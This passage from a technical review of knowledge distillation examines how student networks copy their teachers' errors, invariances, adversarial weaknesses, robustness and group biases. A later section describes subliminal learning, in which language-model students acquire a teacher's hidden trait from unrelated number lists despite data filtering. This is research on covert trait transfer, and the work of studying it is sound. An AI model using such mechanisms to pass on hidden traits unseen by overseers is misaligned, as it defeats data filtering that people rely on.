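of inputs. At 95% accuracy each, that is 90.5%. The single IMDB teacher was 79.4% accurate and its student 80.4%, so they would agree on 68% of reviews by chance. The student therefore achieved $(0.865-0.68)/(1-0.68)$, or about 58%, of the agreement that chance leaves available. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) builds its similarity score on the same correction. Even the 58% can't all count as transfer, since two networks trained separately also tend to fail on the same difficult reviews.

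On CIFAR-100, a teacher's own student often agreed with it only slightly more than students distilled from an unrelated teacher did. Most of the agreement was therefore not specific to the teacher.

Lack of capacity can't explain the shortfall, because a student with the teacher's architecture could copy the teacher exactly. More varied data helped only a little. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, student and teacher agreed on 86% of the test set with the best of many augmentation methods, compared with 84.5% with ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature.

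Stanton and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was optimization, meaning that training failed to find a solution that existed. They showed this with a student that had the same 20-layer architecture as its teacher. The student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still settled on a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but agreement jumped to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%.

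Optimization explains only part of the disagreement. With light augmentation, the 56-layer students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the training images but still disagreed with them on more than 15% of test images, so matching on the training images did not determine the students' answers on other images. Adding training images constrains the student's function more, but it also makes the teacher harder to match.

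In the same study, CKA was a poor predictor of agreement. Students that started from the teacher's initial weights had CKA scores of 0.89 to 0.95 with the teacher at three depths, slightly higher than students that started from random weights. Agreement with the teacher was 77% in both groups.

### A larger test with two controls

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained over 4,000 models on images, sound and text. In most experiments they trained three teachers and, for each setting, ten students per teacher. Their two controls, described earlier, were an independent network with the teacher's initial weights and a student of the empty teacher. They call training on the empty teacher "random control distillation", although its target is uniform rather than random. In practice, this training is the same as label smoothing, a standard safeguard against overconfidence.

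The paper compares each distilled student with a control that had the same starting weights and data order. It tests whether the student's outputs were consistently closer to the teacher's on four measures of similarity, correcting for the number of tests. Such tests can detect very small effects, so the size of each difference matters as well as its significance. The table gives the share of test inputs on which each network disagreed with the first teacher. The distilled students were trained with a weight of 0.9 on the teacher's outputs and 0.1 on the labels.

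| Task | Independent network | Best empty-teacher student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, same architecture | 15.3% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| The same, with augmented images | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| TinyImageNet, smaller student | 49.8% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| ImageNet, smaller student | 26.4% | 25.9% | 23.5% |
| Spoken commands, same architecture | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Shakespeare text, same architecture | 24.6% | 24.2% | 18.2% |

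The first two rows show that the result depends heavily on the teacher. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Without augmentation (random distortions of the training images), the teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly and with near certainty, so its outputs were almost identical to the labels. A student could learn little from them beyond the labels, and its agreement with the teacher rose by only 0.2 points. With augmentation, the teacher's training accuracy fell to 84% and its test accuracy rose from 60.5% to 63.9%. Its students disagreed with it 6 points less often than the independent networks did.

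The weak result without augmentation may be partly due to the temperature. All the experiments in the table used a temperature of 1, but Hinton and colleagues proposed higher temperatures for teachers that are almost certain of every answer. Stanton and colleagues found that at a temperature of 1, a student taught by three 56-layer networks was no better than a student taught by one. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced transfer, but they tested them only on ImageNet and Shakespeare, where transfer was already strong at 1. Those results don't show what a higher temperature would do for a teacher that has memorized its training data.

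As in the earlier accuracy comparisons, the empty teacher often produced the most accurate students, but distillation gave the best accuracy on ImageNet and Shakespeare. On ImageNet, the distilled students reached 70.3%, compared with 68.0% for independent networks and 68.4% for the best students of the empty teacher.

This control was useful in the ImageNet experiment, where a student of the empty teacher unexpectedly came closer to the real teacher than any distilled student did on one measure of distance between probabilities. This is probably because the real teacher spreads its probabilities widely, so any student that also spreads its probabilities looks similar to it.

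### Matching activations

Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested a representation-matching loss on NanoGPT, a six-block transformer that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. They added a squared-error loss on the output of one block. At the highest weight, disagreement with the teacher fell from 25.2% to 24.1% when they matched block 4, and to 20.4% when they matched block 5. Both differences were significant.

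These gains are probably overstated. The control figure of 25.2% and all the other numbers reported for that control are identical to those for the control in a different experiment, in which the student was half as wide. An independent network of NanoGPT's full size disagreed with the teacher on 24.6% of characters. The students' test losses also resemble those of the full-size network, so 24.6% is probably the right baseline. Matching block 4 gains only half a point over that baseline, and matching block 5 gains 4.2 points.

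Even the smaller figure for block 5 is evidence that matching activations can lead a student to give some of the teacher's answers. Output matching on the same network did better, with 18.2% disagreement. The order fits the argument about readouts, because an error at block 4 passes through two more blocks before the output and an error at block 5 passes through only one.

### Copying the teacher's errors

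Overall agreement combines two kinds of answers. Mason-Williams and colleagues separate the inputs that the teacher gets right from those it gets wrong, and measure the gain over the best control on each:

$$\Delta_{\text{right}} = A_{\text{right}}(S) - A_{\text{right}}(C), \qquad \Delta_{\text{wrong}} = A_{\text{wrong}}(S) - A_{\text{wrong}}(C),$$

where $A$ is agreement with the teacher, $S$ is the student and $C$ the control. They call the transfer negatively asymmetric if $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ is larger. It was larger in nearly every experiment where transfer was substantial. On Shakespeare, agreement rose by up to 10 points on the teacher's errors and by just over 2 points on its correct answers. On augmented TinyImageNet it rose by about 12 points on the errors. Matching the activations of either block produced the same pattern.

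*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) covers 30 pairs of networks that identify what produced a spray of particles in a collider. In all 30, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same network did when trained without the teacher.

A planted error makes the effect easier to trace. Mason-Williams and colleagues changed every "the" in a text to "tha" and trained a NanoGPT teacher on it. They then counted how often each model completed "th" as "the" and how often as "tha".

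| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Independent network | 106 | 665 |
| Student, teacher weight 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Student, teacher weight 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student, teacher weight 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

The independent network's 106 completions may come from words such as "that". The student was no different from the independent network at a weight of 0.1, but had nearly the same tendency as the teacher at 0.9.

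The loss can also affect whether a student picks up a rare error from its teacher. In *ErrOPD* (2026), a teacher language model cut lists short after the seventh item in about 2% of its samples. Students trained with the usual KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's probabilities, made the same error in 1.5% of their samples. Students trained with the reverse divergence, which averages over the student's own probabilities, never made it in 6,400 samples. The reverse divergence barely penalizes a student for never doing something that its teacher does occasionally.

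### The gradient argument

Mason-Williams and colleagues explain error copying with the gradient of the standard loss. Let $w$ be the weight on the teacher's outputs and $y_k$ be 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. At a temperature of 1, the gradient for the student's logit $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_{S,k} - \big[(1-w)\,y_k + w\,p_{T,k}\big].$$

Training therefore moves the student towards a blend of the label and the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives a picture of a cat 0.3 for "cat" and 0.7 for "fox". With $w=0.9$, the blend is 0.37 for "cat" and 0.63 for "fox", so the student learns the teacher's mistake. With $w=0.5$, the blend is 0.65 for "cat" and 0.35 for "fox", so the student learns the correct answer. A teacher that makes no errors on the training data gives the student no wrong answers to copy, which fits the first TinyImageNet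 result.

The argument is incomplete. At $w=0.5$ the teacher's output can never outweigh the label on a training image, yet this weight still lowered disagreement on augmented TinyImageNet from 19.6% to 15.4%. Much of the effect on new images must come from smaller probabilities that add up over many training images. The derivation also covers only output matching, as the researchers acknowledge, although they saw the asymmetry with activation matching too.

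The gradient argument explains why students copy errors, but not why they would copy errors more readily than correct answers. When the teacher is right, its answer matches the label, so a control network learns that answer without a teacher.

### Is there simply more room to copy errors?

The controls already agree with the teacher on most of its correct answers, so distillation can't raise that agreement much. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two accurate models can't disagree much. A fairer comparison would measure the share of the remaining disagreement that distillation removes on each kind of input.

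The averages for augmented TinyImageNet aren't enough to answer this. Overall agreement rose by 6 points, so if agreement on the teacher's errors rose by 12 points, agreement on its correct answers must have risen by about 2.6. How much room agreement had to rise depends on how many of the teacher's errors the independent network got right, and the averages are consistent with a wide range of values for that number. The table shows the results for two of them.

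| Teacher's errors that the control got right | Disagreement removed on correct answers | Disagreement removed on errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 of 5.5 points (47%) | 12 of 45 points (27%) |
| 25% | 2.6 of 14 points (19%) | 12 of 30 points (41%) |

In the first case the student picked up the teacher's correct answers more readily, and in the second its errors.

*Semi-Online Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Liu and Huang, 2021) compared several methods on CIFAR-100 and reported how often teacher and student disagreed, and what share of their matching answers was wrong. The teacher was right on 78.9% of test images. We can calculate from these numbers that a student trained without the teacher gave the teacher's answer on 86.7% of the images the teacher got right and 35.9% of those it got wrong. For a student trained with the contrastive loss of Tian and colleagues, the figures were 88.7%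 and 41.4%.

Agreement with the teacher rose by 1.9 points on correct answers and 5.5 points on errors, so this transfer is negatively asymmetric by the measure of Mason-Williams and colleagues. But the contrastive loss removed 15% of the remaining disagreement on correct answers and only 9% on errors, while ordinary output matching removed 9% and 2%. The asymmetry can therefore reverse when gains are measured as a share of the disagreement that remained. The differences are small and come from one pair of networks, so they can't show that students generally copy correct answers more than errors.

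There is strong evidence that distillation copies a teacher's errors, but not that it copies them more readily than correct answers. The copied errors matter to anyone using the student in either case. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses how a student can keep getting closer to an imperfect teacher after it has stopped getting closer to the truth.

### More similar representations, more shared errors

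Liu and colleagues also measured CKA, so theirs is one of the few experiments that compare how similar the representations are with how similar the answers are. In mutual learning, teacher and student train together from scratch, and each learns to match the other's outputs. Collaborative learning also trains them together, but towards a target that combines their outputs. Liu and colleagues propose a semi-online method, which trains a copy of the teacher's last layers along with the student. The copy learns from the labels, the fixed teacher and the student, and the student learns from the labels and the copy.

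| Training method | CKA with teacher | Disagreement | Matching answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.720 | 24.0% | 10.0% |
| Attention loss | 0.729 | 23.8% | 10.0% |
| Contrastive loss | 0.736 | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Output matching | 0.797 | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Collaborative learning | 0.882 | 20.4% | 11.0% |
| Mutual learning | 0.882 | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Semi-online method | 0.889 | 16.3% | 11.6% |

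Among the answers that students shared with their teachers, more were wrong under the three methods with the highest CKA than under ordinary output matching. Liu and colleagues attribute the high error rate for mutual learning to a teacher that is unreliable early in training. Since that teacher also learns from the student, some of the shared errors may have started with the student.

However, CKA does not reliably predict which students agree with the teacher more often. The contrastive student had a lower CKA than the output-matched student but agreed with the teacher more often. Mutual and collaborative learning had the same CKA, but their disagreement rates differed by three points. The semi-online student had both the highest CKA and the highest agreement, and fewer of its matching answers were wrong than under mutual learning. The rate of shared wrong answers was 10% even for the student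 with no teacher, so 10% is the baseline.

### When data are scarce

In most of these experiments, the student and teacher had the same amount of training data, but Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave the student less in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. They trained pairs of students that differed only in whether they learned from labels or from the teacher's outputs, and varied the share of the teacher's data used for both.

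Distillation raised accuracy from 74.4% to 76.5% with all of CIFAR-100, and from 35.4% to 60.8% with a tenth of the data. Label smoothing never added more than 0.6 points on this data set. Softer targets may therefore explain much of the gain with the full data set, but they can't explain the 25-point gain with a tenth of it, where the teacher's outputs carry information from images that the student never saw.

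Agreement with the teacher rose most where accuracy rose most. Lanzillotta and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment with the teacher may drive the gains on small data sets, and as a partial correction to Stanton and colleagues. But some of the correlation is automatic, because a student's accuracy limits how often it can agree with the teacher. If the teacher is 74% accurate, a student that is 35% accurate can agree with it on at most 61% of images, and a student that is 61% accurate can agree on at most 86%. Comparison with a student distilled from an unrelated teacher would show how much of the rise was specific to this teacher.

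On image tasks, output matching also made the students' representations more like the teacher's, although training did not use the teacher's activations. Distilled students had higher CKA with the teacher than label-trained students did, especially with little data. Distilled students that began from different random weights also resembled one another more than label-trained students did. But in language models, the distilled student's CKA with the teacher was often lower than the label-trained student's, even where distillation improved the student's predictions.

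### Reporting what the student lost

Reporting only a benchmark score hides these differences. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, uses "retention assumption" for the mistaken belief that a student with the teacher's score has also kept the abilities that made the score trustworthy. Wang proposes that each distillation paper include a short "Distillation Loss Statement". It would name the student's intended use and main score, the other abilities that matter for that use, and the difficult inputs used to test them. It would also list where the student departs from the teacher, which relevant losses nobody measured, and why the remaining losses are acceptable.

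Wang sets no numerical limits, because a loss that is harmless in a toy classifier could be serious in a medical assistant. Wang also allows a student to differ from its teacher when it corrects an error, such as writing "tha". This matters because students readily copy errors. Wang concedes that many abilities are hard to measure, particularly when researchers can see only the teacher's answers.

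The template doesn't require a control network. Without one, someone could report 85% agreement with the teacher as preserved behaviour when a network trained without the teacher would have reached 83%. It would take four numbers to add how often the student and an independent network each match the teacher's correct answers and its errors.

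## Does the student inherit the teacher's invariances, weaknesses and biases?

Two networks can give the same answer for most photographs yet rely on different parts of the image or respond differently to slight changes in it. Ojha and colleagues tested whether such traits pass to a student even though the distillation loss does not explicitly target them. Many did in part, and how much depended on the loss, the layer it was applied to and the two architectures.

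They compared output matching, Romero and colleagues' hint loss at a middle layer, and Tian and colleagues' contrastive loss at the penultimate layer. Every student also learned from labels, and each result is the average of two training runs.

The first trait Ojha and colleagues tested was which regions of an image the network uses. They used Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions that most support a given class. For each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, they checked whether the distilled student's map or an independent student's map was closer to the teacher's. Without any transfer, each would be closer about half the time. The distilled student's map was closer clearly more than half the time after output matching or contrastive training, and slightly more than half the time after hint training. The measure counts only which student was closer, so it doesn't show how close the maps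 became.

### Images made to fool the teacher

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has changed very slightly to alter a network's answer. Ojha and colleagues made such images using the teacher's gradients, kept the roughly 85% that fooled the teacher, and showed them to the students. The table gives the share of these images that changed each student's answer. ResNets and VGGs are convolutional networks, and ViT is a vision transformer.

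| Teacher and student | Independent | Output matching | Mid-layer hints | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 into ResNet18 | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| VGG19 into VGG11 | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| VGG19 into ResNet18 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| ViT into ResNet18 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| VGG19 into VGG11, images made for a ResNet18 | 69.0% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 70.6% |

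The last row is a control that tests whether distillation makes students easier to fool in general, using images made for some other network. Distillation raised the fooling rate on those images by less than two points, compared with 7 to 17 points on images made for the teacher in the same pair. Most of the added weakness was therefore specific to the teacher. It didn't depend on better accuracy either, because distilled students that were no more accurate than the independent one were still fooled more often. But a student counts as fooled whenever its answer changes, so these figures don't show that it made the same mistake as the teacher.

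### Colour invariance

Ojha and colleagues next trained a ResNet50 teacher on photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They trained its ResNet18 students only on photographs with normal colours. They then altered the colours of 50,000 test images and counted how often each network gave the same answer before and after. The teacher did so 92.5% of the time. The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher trained without the colour changes.

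| Student | Colour-trained teacher | Ordinary teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Output matching | 82.1% | 74.0% |
| Contrastive | 79.4% | 71.3% |
| Mid-layer hints | 72.2% | 72.4% |

Output matching closed about half the gap between the independent student and the teacher. Nearly three points of that gain also appeared with the ordinary teacher, so about eight points came from the teacher's invariance. The contrastive loss also transferred about eight points. Accuracy can't explain the difference between the two columns, since the output-matched students were 71% accurate with either teacher.

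Invariance to cropping and to small shifts followed the same pattern, with gains from output matching and contrastive training but none from hints.

A preference for shape over texture was harder to transfer. Ojha and colleagues measured it on images with the outline of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A teacher trained on photographs repainted in random artistic styles went by shape in 81% of its correct decisions, compared with 21% for an independent student. With a high weight on the teacher's outputs, output matching raised the student's share to 50%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 70.0% to 61.5%. With a low weight, the student kept its accuracy but reached only 26%.

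### Why later layers usually transferred more

Hints applied to the middle of the network failed to pass on colour invariance, so Ojha and colleagues moved the hint loss through seven positions, from an early layer to the logits. The student's invariance increased as the loss moved deeper. They suggest that when a middle layer is matched, the rest of the student can still work differently from the teacher.

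Another possible reason is that the teacher's middle layer still responds to colour and its later layers discard the information. A student could then match the middle layer perfectly without becoming invariant to colour. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and both may be true.

Matching later layers didn't transfer every trait better. Mid-layer hints transferred more adversarial weakness from VGG19 to VGG11 than the other two losses did. The same happened in one of three pairs on CIFAR-100, where hints raised the fooling rate from 31% to 63% and the other losses raised it to about 49%. Adversarial changes are small and detailed, so perhaps they work partly through features that the earlier layers compute. If so, the best layer to match would depend on where in the teacher the trait arises.

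Ojha and colleagues also used CKA on 100 images to compare the ResNet18 student's layers with the teacher's. Output matching made the layers more similar than the hint loss did, although only the hint loss compared activations directly. Output matching also did better than the hint loss on colour invariance.

### The decision-boundary account

It seems odd that a student could learn how its teacher treats altered colours without seeing any. Ojha and colleagues explain it with a linear classifier, which computes one score, $w\cdot x+b$, and chooses between two classes by its sign. A student trained on labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1 has to satisfy only

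$$(w\cdot x_i+b)\,y_i>0,$$

and many different boundaries do so. A student trained on the teacher's scores has to satisfy

$$w_S\cdot x_i+b_S=w_T\cdot x_i+b_T .$$

With $m$ input features there are $m+1$ unknowns. If the student matches the teacher on $m+1$ inputs that don't all lie in one hyperplane (a line when $m=2$), the only solution is the teacher's own weights. The student then agrees with the teacher on every input.

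Suppose the two features are shape and colour, and the teacher's score is twice the shape feature, so it ignores colour. The teacher scores three training inputs with features $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(2,1)$ as 2, −2 and 4. A student could get all three labels right using only colour, but to reproduce all three scores it must give shape a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 0. It therefore becomes colour-invariant without seeing any recoloured input. If the third input were $(2,2)$, the student could reproduce the scores from colour alone, just as it could use the background instead of the animal in the photographs of cows and camels.

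Deep networks have no such guarantee. Ojha and colleagues tested how far the idea extends to them by drawing a plane through each of several sets of three test digits and comparing the classes that teacher and student assigned across it. On ordinary digits, the overlap was 0.91 for an independent student, 0.93 for output matching and hints, and 0.91 for contrastive training. The differences were much larger on coloured digits that only the teacher had trained on. The account fits these results, but the colour-invariance students closed at most half the gap, so their training images only partly determined the boundary.

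### Unequal accuracy between groups

A student can also inherit a teacher's unequal accuracy across groups of people. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to classify gender from 24,000 photographs of faces, 4,000 from each of six racial groups and none from a seventh. The student had the same architecture but was trained on only 3,850 photographs, 2,000 of them from the seventh group. When trained on labels alone, the student was about equally accurate for all seven groups. The teacher was more accurate overall but relatively poor on the seventh group. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs raised its overall accuracy, but the gain was smaller for the seventh group, so the student's accuracy became unequal across groups.

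This risk is realistic because someone who checked only average accuracy would see an improvement. The evidence that the teacher's bias caused this result is weaker than the evidence on colour. More than half of the student's own photographs came from the missing group, so any teacher might have helped less with that group. A control with an unbiased teacher would have settled this.

### Does robustness pass from teacher to student?

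If a student can inherit its teacher's weakness to adversarial images, it might also inherit resistance to them. Networks usually gain this resistance through adversarial training. At every step, an algorithm searches for the small change to each image that most increases the network's loss, and the network trains on the changed image. The search is slow, so a student that could inherit resistance while training on ordinary images would need much less computation.

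Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, found that students sometimes inherit their teacher's robustness. Their adversarially trained teacher classified 44.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Students trained only to match its outputs on unaltered images scored 40.1% with the same architecture and 38.2% with a smaller one, while students of an ordinary teacher scored zero. But when a larger teacher scored 45.8% on attacked images, its student scored only 5.5%, even though the student scored 92.5% on unaltered images, compared with the teacher's 84.4%. On CIFAR-100, robustness fell from 28.4% in the teacher to 1.3% in the student. This may happen because, as in the linear example, ordinary images vary little in the directions that attackers use, so matching the teacher on them barely constrains the student in those directions.

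The natural remedy is to train on attacked images. Goldblum and colleagues compare the student's output on an attacked image $x+\delta$ with the teacher's output on the original:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x+\delta),\,T(x)\big).$$

This raised the smaller student to 50.2%, above its teacher. Some of that robustness must come from training on the attacked images, so the fair baseline is the same network after adversarial training without a teacher. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DARD*, ran that comparison on CIFAR-10. The distilled network scored higher than the baseline under one common attack (50.7% vs. 49.7%) but lower under AutoAttack, a tougher combination of attacks (45.8% vs. 46.6%).

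A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, trained a ResNet18 on the outputs of several teachers. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for four of them and the share of the student's attacked training images that also worked against the teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Attacks also effective on teacher |
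|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | 73.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| Rebuffi | 64.2% | 50.9% | 68% |
| Gowal | 63.4% | 41.1% | 15% |
| Chen | 56.9% | 52.2% | 98% |

The weakest teacher produced the most robust student. The two poor teachers stayed very confident on images that were hard for the student. When the researchers made a good teacher more confident by mixing the true labels into its outputs, its students became less stable under attack, which is evidence that the teacher's confidence was part of the cause.

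In a later paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), the same researchers trace the problem to particular images. They trained 60 ResNet18s in six ways, and all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack. The number fell to 1,559 for a much larger network, so these images depend on features that a small student can't represent robustly. If the teacher labels them confidently, the student can fit them only by memorizing noise. Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a simplified two-layer network, and that an uncertain teacher prevents it. In a test of five distillation methods on CIFAR-10, students of a confident teacher averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.6% for students of an uncertain one. The difference barely showed on unaltered images, where accuracy was 84% and 85%.

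Those results all come from matching outputs, but De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, matched features. The aim was certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no change to an image within a set limit can alter the network's answer. The student's main loss rewarded provable robustness, and a second loss pulled its last features on attacked images towards the teacher's features on the originals. The table gives results from single runs on CIFAR-10 with the smaller of two limits.

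| Distillation | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 63.5% |
| Outputs | 80.6% | 63.7% |
| Features, last layer | 81.6% | 64.6% |
| Features, one layer earlier | 80.8% | 63.1% |
| Features, last layer, non-robust teacher | 81.5% | 62.5% |

In the last row, a non-robust teacher raised ordinary accuracy just as much, but it lowered certified accuracy below that of a student with no teacher. The benefit to robustness therefore depended on the teacher's robustness, much as colour invariance depended on a colour-trained teacher. The advantage of matching last-layer features over no distillation persisted over six repetitions. Its lead over matching outputs is less certain, because it is about one point in a single run and De Palma had chosen the teacher for its success with feature matching.

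De Palma suggests that features work better because the student can learn a readout that differs from the teacher's. The certification loss trains that readout and also accounts for most of the provable robustness, since the teacher's own certified accuracy was about 1%. Matching outputs under attack can also work. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports students that have strong certified accuracy and keep much of their teachers' robustness. Lee and Chung's earlier paper notes that methods that avoid the slow search for attacks by matching features or gradients only on unaltered images lose some robustness.

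### Traits in unrelated data

In all these experiments, the trait concerned the same kind of image that the student trained on. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, and published in *Nature* in 2026, that language models can also pick up a trait from data unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and have it continue lists of numbers. They train a student on the lists, then ask it about animals. One student, quoted in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), answered, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Students often name the teacher's favourite animal, though the lists never mention one.

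The effect is most reliable when teacher and student are copies of the same model, and Cloud and colleagues have a theoretical explanation for that. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how the output for some input responds to small changes in the weights. On that input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of squared-error training with step size $\eta$ then changes the student's weights by

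$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\;\geq\;0 .$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. A student trained on numbers the teacher generated can therefore pick up the teacher's preference about animals, if the numbers and the preference depend on some of the same weights. If the models start from different weights, $J$ differs between them and their outputs already differ for other reasons, so the student's step can point away from the teacher's change.

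The argument covers only small changes to the weights. Training from scratch changes them a lot, which may be why Stanton and colleagues found that student image networks agreed no more with their teacher when they started from the same random weights.

It also shows only that a shared start is enough for transfer, not that it is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether it is necessary, using small language models trained on filtered number lists. They counted the students that preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did.

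| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: data order, different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: the whole pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 points |
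| OLMo: random starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo: training text, different starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

Transfer occurred more often than chance in every condition, and also between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it was far weaker without one. The medians overstate transfer in the weak conditions because they exclude every student that failed to beat the controls. Only the rows for a whole pretrained model meet the theory's requirement, since models that began pretraining with the same random weights have different weights by the end of it.

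In language model distillation, deleting every mention of a trait from the training data therefore doesn't reliably keep it out of the student, especially when the teacher and student come from the same base model. The argument depends on shared starting weights, which a person and a network don't have, so it gives no reason to expect a student to pick up human traits from unrelated human data.

Matching the teacher's full output probabilities seems to remove the advantage of the teacher and student sharing a model. Tang and colleagues found that the trait transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though the training text mentioned no animals. But the teacher's probabilities still include animal names as possible next words. When they removed those names from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's most likely words, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained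 from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Much of this transfer was therefore direct imitation of the trait.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a representational explanation. As *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes it, the instruction to love cats acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's text. This would help explain why transfer works best between copies of one model, since a given direction in activation space has the same effect in both.

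The student may not acquire exactly the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that training on one teacher's numbers can also strengthen related traits, so a teacher that prefers emerald may shift its student towards similar colours. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that most experiments use teachers that like the target, such as owls, so a student that answers "owl" may have acquired the teacher's liking for owls or only a tendency to mention them.

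## Does the student behave like the teacher on unfamiliar kinds of data?

A student trained only on photographs can agree with its teacher about sketches more often than an independently trained student does. The gain is usually modest, and some students still disagree with their teachers about most sketches.

### Sketches, edges and silhouettes

Ojha and colleagues distilled students on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested them on five kinds of altered image: sketches, photographs repainted in another style, edge drawings, silhouettes, and cue-conflict images, which combine one object's shape with another's texture. The table shows how often a VGG19 teacher and its ResNet18 student chose the same class, right or wrong.

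| Images | Independent | Output matching | Mid-layer hints | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.6% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 78.4% |
| Sketches | 33.6% | 37.6% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| Stylized | 21.7% | 28.8% | 27.2% | 30.8% |
| Cue conflict | 22.8% | 29.3% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| Edges | 26.3% | 31.3% | 29.7% | 35.0% |
| Silhouettes | 12.8% | 31.3% | 10.0% | 37.8% |

The largest jump, from about 12% to over 30%, is hard to interpret because Ojha and colleagues report it for edges in their text but for silhouettes in their table. The output-matching results for the two sets are also identical, including error bars of 5 points, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

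Distillation raised the student's agreement with its teacher by 3 to 9 points on the altered images other than silhouettes, compared with 1 to 3 points on ordinary photographs. Ojha and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that agreement had more room to rise on unfamiliar images. Their results support that explanation, because the contrastive loss removed about the same share of the remaining disagreement on ordinary photographs (11%) as on sketches, stylized images, cue-conflict images and edges (10 to 12%).

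The second pair was two vision transformers, Swin-Base and the smaller Swin-Tiny. Output matching raised their agreement from 51.4% to 56.9% on sketches and from 33.8% to 38.4% on stylized images, while the other two losses added only 1 to 3 points on each. For this pair, output matching had a somewhat stronger effect on unfamiliar data, removing 6 to 16% of the disagreement on the altered images compared with 5% on ordinary photographs.

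Ojha and colleagues did not compare these students with students of an unrelated teacher or report accuracy on the altered images, so some of the gain may not come from this particular teacher.

### Coloured digits

Neither network had trained on sketches, but in another experiment Ojha and colleagues trained the teacher on kinds of data that the students did not train on. The teacher trained on grey handwritten digits, digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and digits pasted onto patches of photographs. The students had the same architecture but trained only on the grey digits. The table shows the students' accuracy and how much their class regions overlapped with the teacher's on planes drawn through sets of three test digits.

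| Student | Accuracy, coloured | Overlap, coloured | Accuracy, photo patches | Overlap, photo patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 72.9% | 0.416 | 56.1% | 0.469 |
| Output matching | 91.8% | 0.671 | 67.9% | 0.587 |
| Hints | 97.1% | 0.798 | 64.1% | 0.654 |
| Contrastive | 84.0% | 0.473 | 60.4% | 0.486 |

All the students were about 99% accurate on grey digits, so an ordinary test would have missed these differences.

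Accuracy and similarity to the teacher did not always rise together. The contrastive loss raised accuracy on coloured digits by 11 points but barely changed the student's overlap with the teacher. On photo patches, the output-matched student was more accurate than the hint-trained one, but its class regions were less like the teacher's. The overlap is a rough measure because it averages only 50 planes, and most points on a plane are blends of digits, not real digits.

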